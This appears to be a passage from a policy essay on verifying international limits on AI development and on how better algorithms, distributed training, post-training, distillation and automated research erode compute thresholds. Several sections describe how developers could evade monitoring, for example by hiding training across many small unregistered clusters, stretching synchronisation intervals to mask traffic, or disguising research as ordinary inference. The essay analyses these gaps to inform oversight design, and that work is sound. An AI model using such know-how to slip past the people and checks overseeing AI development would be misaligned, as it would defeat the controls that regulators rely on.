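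Such warnings could keep one government from mistaking a rival's rapid progress for preparations to attack. They also need less verification than a ban. If China listed ten large data centres, American analysts could look for an eleventh in satellite pictures and ask about it. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, members similarly listed their largest warships and promised to tell one another when they replaced them, although the treaty also limited those ships.

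A warning system depends on governments being willing to give warnings, and a government that hoped to gain a decisive advantage from a training run would have little reason to announce it. Announcing a run honestly does not make it safe, either. The system is most useful against misunderstandings and accidents, and it would give officials practice in exchanging the kind of information a stricter agreement would require.

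### Why states might refuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI capabilities, inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would lose its technological lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American official may consider even such a short lead too valuable to give up, especially if AI research is about to accelerate.

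Harack and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to address the general problem. In this dilemma, two sides would both gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to cheat. Cooperation becomes less risky if each side can check on the other. Better missile verification made new agreements possible towards the end of the Cold War, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

This is a good reply to a government that would stop if it could be sure its rival had stopped, but it wouldn't persuade one that would rather win. Scher and colleagues respond that a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten the winner too, but they admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

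Wasil and colleagues accept that every method of detecting cheating has weaknesses and propose combining several, so that a cluster hidden from satellites might still appear in electricity data or customs records. The combination helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. If three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a site and are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will detect it. But a small site is hard to see from space, uses little electricity and needs few chips, so all three may well miss it.

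Even when an inspector finds a violation, other governments still have to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze enforcement or legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but they note that such problems might cause an agreement to fail before the technical limits do.

Other critics, including the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, oppose global control of AI on principle. One concern is that few governments would be in charge. Under MIRI's draft, France and India would have to place their clusters under monitoring but would have no vote on the executive council unless the United States and China admitted them. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to negotiate for a seat, but smaller countries would have much less leverage.

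Verification researchers have a better answer to worries about intrusion, which is to limit what inspectors learn. Like Sastry and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues would let inspectors learn little more than whether a run breaks the rules. Harack and colleagues want to build special-purpose verification equipment for the same reason. These proposals do not address objections to the ban itself.

### Diplomacy in 2026

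The United States and China began to discuss AI risks more formally in 2026. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. These plans resemble the early steps that Scher and colleagues describe and could develop into a system of mutual warning.

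Some support for slowing down has come from AI companies. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see things that satellites can't, but they are there at the company's invitation and don't report to a foreign government.

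No state has publicly agreed to let another state or an international body verify its AI development. The nearest equivalent is the American system of checks on exported chips, which foreign buyers accept as a condition of sale. These checks are one-way and give China no right to count chips in the United States.

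## How better algorithms and spread-out training weaken compute tracking

A legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations finds dangerous models only while it takes roughly that much computation to build one, and better algorithms lower the requirement every year. If they improve by a factor *g* each year, a capability that first needed *C* operations will need, after *t* years,

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, and better algorithms divide the operations needed to reproduce it by *g* each year. If *g* is 3, another developer could reproduce it two years later with 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If *g* is 6, the developer would need 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴.

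Chips also get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing speed a dollar can buy has doubled every two years. If that rate continues and *g* is 3, a training run that costs $500 million today would cost about $28 million in two years.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60, partly because researchers measure different things.

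In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well language models predicted standard texts. They fitted a formula in which a model's error depends on its size, its training data and its year of publication. From the effect of the year, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, so *g* is a little under 3. This estimate covers only pre-training, the large initial run on general data, and excludes any improvements developers make to a model afterwards.

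The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. In Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers behind the estimate calls this assumption clearly false. He reports a critic's argument that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score for 179 models. They assumed that

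capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. That gives *g* = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But *k* varied a lot between families. Llama 2 alone implies that *g* is about 4, and Llama 3.1 alone implies about 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50.

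MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of several capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. For 2023 to 2025, the median line gives a *g* of 16, and a weighted average gives about 60. The author's overall guess for the following year is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

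This method is sensitive to unusual models. In the full version of the analysis, estimates from single capability levels range from about 2 to 30,000. The AI model Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, using a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth as much, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 and another suspect model lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44, so such cases do not explain most of the result.

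MIRI's number is higher mainly because it measures how fast followers catch up. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train a model on the output of a stronger one (distillation). Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate because they wanted to know what a given amount of training compute achieves by itself. MIRI's analysis also includes improvements after pre-training and ignores the compute a model uses to answer each question, which makes recent models seem to need less compute than they do. The catch-up rate is still the relevant one for a government that wants to stop others from copying a dangerous capability, because such a government doesn't care whether the copier had help.

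The table shows what each estimate would mean for a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

| Source | *g* | Stated range | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,700 |
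| Epoch AI article, author's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10²⁴ | 960 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 240 |

The same training run would need about 96,000 H100s today, and a site that large is hard to hide. Even on the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, the site needed would shrink within two years to about the size at which satellite searches become unreliable, and on the fastest estimate the chips would fit in one room.

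### Finding the leaders and stopping everyone else

Better algorithms also help the owners of the largest clusters. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a given capability the "access effect", and the rising capability of a given budget the "performance effect". They adapted both terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data. If *g* is 3, a developer who uses 10²⁶ operations two years from now will get a result that would take 9 × 10²⁶ with today's methods. So as long as more compute produces better models, the developers with the most compute should reach new capabilities first, and a register of large clusters would still identify them.

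Algorithmic progress may even have helped large developers more than small ones, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small Transformers and LSTMs, the main older design for language models. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Most other changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold at any scale. However, their models had at most 29 million parameters, and they extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

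A lead matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger cluster would improve them very little. Some dangers could be similar. Once a model can help someone make a known pathogen, it matters little that another company has a better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their models for defence, for example to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They warn, however, that attackers may keep the advantage in biotechnology.

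Tracking can therefore serve two aims, and better algorithms affect them differently. If a government wants to find the leading developers, it can keep raising its threshold as clusters grow. It will probably have to, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. To keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, a government has to divide its threshold by *g* every year, and will soon be watching small companies and universities.

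Tracking the leaders at least gives other people a warning. If *g* is 3, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs about four years to reproduce the leader's work. If *g* is 20, it needs about 18 months. Governments could use that time to prepare defences, provided the leader tells them what its model can do.

### Training across many sites

*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Training one model across many small sites undermines the first condition, and better algorithms undermine the second.

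In ordinary training, the chips exchange results about once a second. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Developers have already trained the model INTELLECT-1 this way over the internet. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the sites training INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern of communication.

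This is a problem for the proposal to divide data centres into pods with slow links between them. That design relies on each exchange between pods taking far too long, about 27 minutes for a model with 100 billion parameters. But pods that exchange results after every 38 minutes of work lose only about 40% of their time, even if they stop computing during each exchange. These figures do not show whether a frontier model would learn well with such rare exchanges.

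*Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that when a developer divides a run among several cloud providers, the amount of data and the internet addresses involved might reveal that the parts are connected, but only if the providers share information with one another.

Training spread across many sites still takes as many chips. Under MIRI's draft agreement, which exempts clusters of up to 16 chips from registration, about 500 such clusters could together perform 10²⁶ operations in a year if the distance between them did not reduce their efficiency. None would have to be registered, but someone would still have to buy 8,000 chips for about $250 million. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite searches and cluster thresholds more than it weakens records of chip sales. Smaller runs are harder to catch, because five of these clusters could reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations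 within a year, and 80 chips are easy to buy unnoticed.

*The Closing Window* lists several responses. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the permitted number of chips, which would make tracking more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although a competent developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for the operation directly.

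### Capability gained after pre-training

Developers improve a model after pre-training, for instance by training it on worked examples or rewarding it for correct answers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, cite estimates that such post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its pre-training compute by 5 to 20. When they wrote, post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. With a 20-fold gain, a model pre-trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one pre-trained with 2 × 10²⁶.

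The EU's rules count post-training compute towards the threshold. Heim and Koessler advise against this because the amounts are small and other companies may modify the same model many times. The first reason is weaker now that some newer models, including Grok 4, have used a lot of compute for post-training. But even a complete count wouldn't show how much the model improved, because it only measures how much compute the developer used.

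A model can also do better if it uses more compute for each answer, for example by reasoning at length or by trying many solutions and picking the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The improvement levels off, and a model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make use of most of the compute if it were given 100,000 times the usual amount. A threshold that included inference would depend on what each user does with the model, which the developer cannot know in advance.

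The compute this method needs limits how widely anyone can use it. Running a model for millions of people at high effort takes a large cluster, which an overseer can find. But *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small deployments in different places could together use as much compute as one large cluster, without any of them being conspicuous. A criminal may also need only a few successes. The full version of MIRI's analysis cites an experiment in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

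### Released and distilled models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips to run it can use it, and the cost of training it no longer matters. Pilz and colleagues stress that this is irreversible. *Beyond Training* concludes that oversight then has to focus on the chips that run the model. Running one copy takes few chips, so this would work against a large commercial service but not a small group.

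Distillation has a similar effect even if the developer keeps the parameters secret. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from, using about 3% of the training compute. Followers can use distillation to catch up with the leader but not to overtake it, because someone has to train the stronger model first. This helps explain why MIRI's catch-up rate is so high. It also gives a government another reason to concentrate on the leaders, who decide who may use their models and how closely to watch for copying.

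### The dispute over thresholds

Hooker (2024) attacked the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published that July. Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. She called thresholds as governments had implemented them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also pointed out that no model then in use met the criteria of the 2023 executive order, so the order addressed imagined future harms rather than present ones.

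Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing based on her essay, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other ways to choose which models to examine.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what thresholds are for. They think a threshold should be a first filter that selects models for notification and testing, and the tests then show which safety measures a model needs. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But a regulator can use it before there is a model to test, and can check it with the cloud provider.

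This answers much of Hooker's criticism as it applies to reporting rules, where covering a harmless model does little damage. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that until governments can test models well themselves, thresholds of compute and cost may be "the only tenable proxy available". Hooker's complaint that the order covered no existing model is also weak, because a rule about future models has to be made before they exist.

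Using a compute threshold as a first filter does not answer Hooker's point about small models. Models below the threshold are not selected for testing, and post-training, distillation and better algorithms all increase the number of capable models below any fixed line. Heim and Koessler say that other laws should cover some of these models, and that regulators should update thresholds and combine them with other measures, such as the number of users. Hooker is therefore right about using thresholds to contain a capability, but Heim and Koessler have the better argument about using them to find the leaders. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a clear lack of consensus in the research literature.

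Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, which speeds up the algorithmic progress that makes the threshold obsolete. This effect is probably tiny if crossing the threshold only triggers a reporting duty. A developer that can halve the cost of a $500 million run already saves $250 million by doing so, and avoiding a form adds little incentive. The incentive would be much stronger if runs above the threshold were banned, because more efficient algorithms would then be the only legal way to build a better model.

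### When software does the research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for AI research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming that these companies were close to fully automating this research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined that claim in a later report and wrote that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

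In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. Anthropic also says its models now clearly beat people at making AI training run faster in the same amount of time. Anthropic reported these results itself, and it benefits from them because it sells AI models. The tasks also had measurable scores, which makes them easier to automate than deciding what to study.

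Independent evidence is more mixed. IFP reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a simple forecast in which software does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's own tests showed no recent acceleration in what models can do.

If software does more of the research, a list of human experts will reveal less. A dozen people with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a model, and an overseer who counted staff would see a small company. Methods that rely on insiders would also become less effective, because a group that small might well contain no whistleblower.

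Tracking compute would reveal more, because the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips running them. But their work is mostly inference, with some small experiments. An inspector who looked only for large training runs could approve a cluster that was doing the work of an entire laboratory. To detect this, the inspector would have to find out what the inference was for, which is one of the hardest things to verify. IFP's recommendations also focus mostly on hardware. It wants the US government to help build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, to track chip sales, and to develop ways of monitoring compute without other countries' cooperation.

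Automation could also raise *g* itself. Economists describe the effect with a number *r*, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2ʳ. If *r* is above 1, AI systems that improve AI research could keep speeding up progress without more chips. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. The Epoch AI article considers such acceleration unlikely, because much of past progress seems to have depended on larger training runs. It still gives about a 15% chance to algorithms improving 100,000-fold in a year. In that case, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²¹ a year later, and one H100 could do the training in a month, which a register of chips could not prevent.

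### Why limits on compute lead back to limits on research

Because *g* compounds, people who want to stop superintelligence permanently, or for decades, cannot rely on a fixed limit on compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. Lowering the thresholds works for a while, but each reduction extends the controls to more people and more ordinary computers.

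Better algorithms would soon weaken the limits in MIRI's draft agreement. Scher and colleagues note that some strong models are already close to its ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴. If *g* is 3, developers could train an equally capable model under the ceiling in about 15 months. After five and a half years they could do it with 10²² operations, which the draft lets anyone use without approval. If *g* is 20, they could reach that lower level in two years.

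The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as training. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same case. It proposes forbidding individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, but adds that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever". Even if governments banned new models, people could study the existing ones, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to design more efficient algorithms. Supporters of hardware controls therefore have to watch researchers too, which brings back the problems of privacy and vague definitions that made tracking hardware attractive.

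However, the limit on compute might slow research too. Engineers at leading laboratories report that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers without large clusters would have trouble telling which ideas work. Some methods, such as training models to reason, would probably have been useless on the small models of 2019. Followers would also have no new, stronger models to learn from. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains grow with scale, part of the measured *g* comes from growing clusters and would disappear if they stopped growing. The Epoch AI article calculates from their results that *g* is about 2.2 for runs of around 10²³ operations. At that rate, the compute needed for a capability would take almost six years to fall a hundredfold.

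That would give a limit on compute more time to work and weaken the case for a ban on research. But the article also argues that much of the recent progress came from better training data, which may depend less on large clusters, and that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Existing models, which MIRI's draft lets people keep using, could also search for better algorithms. The draft would ban that research, but on a power meter it would look like ordinary inference.
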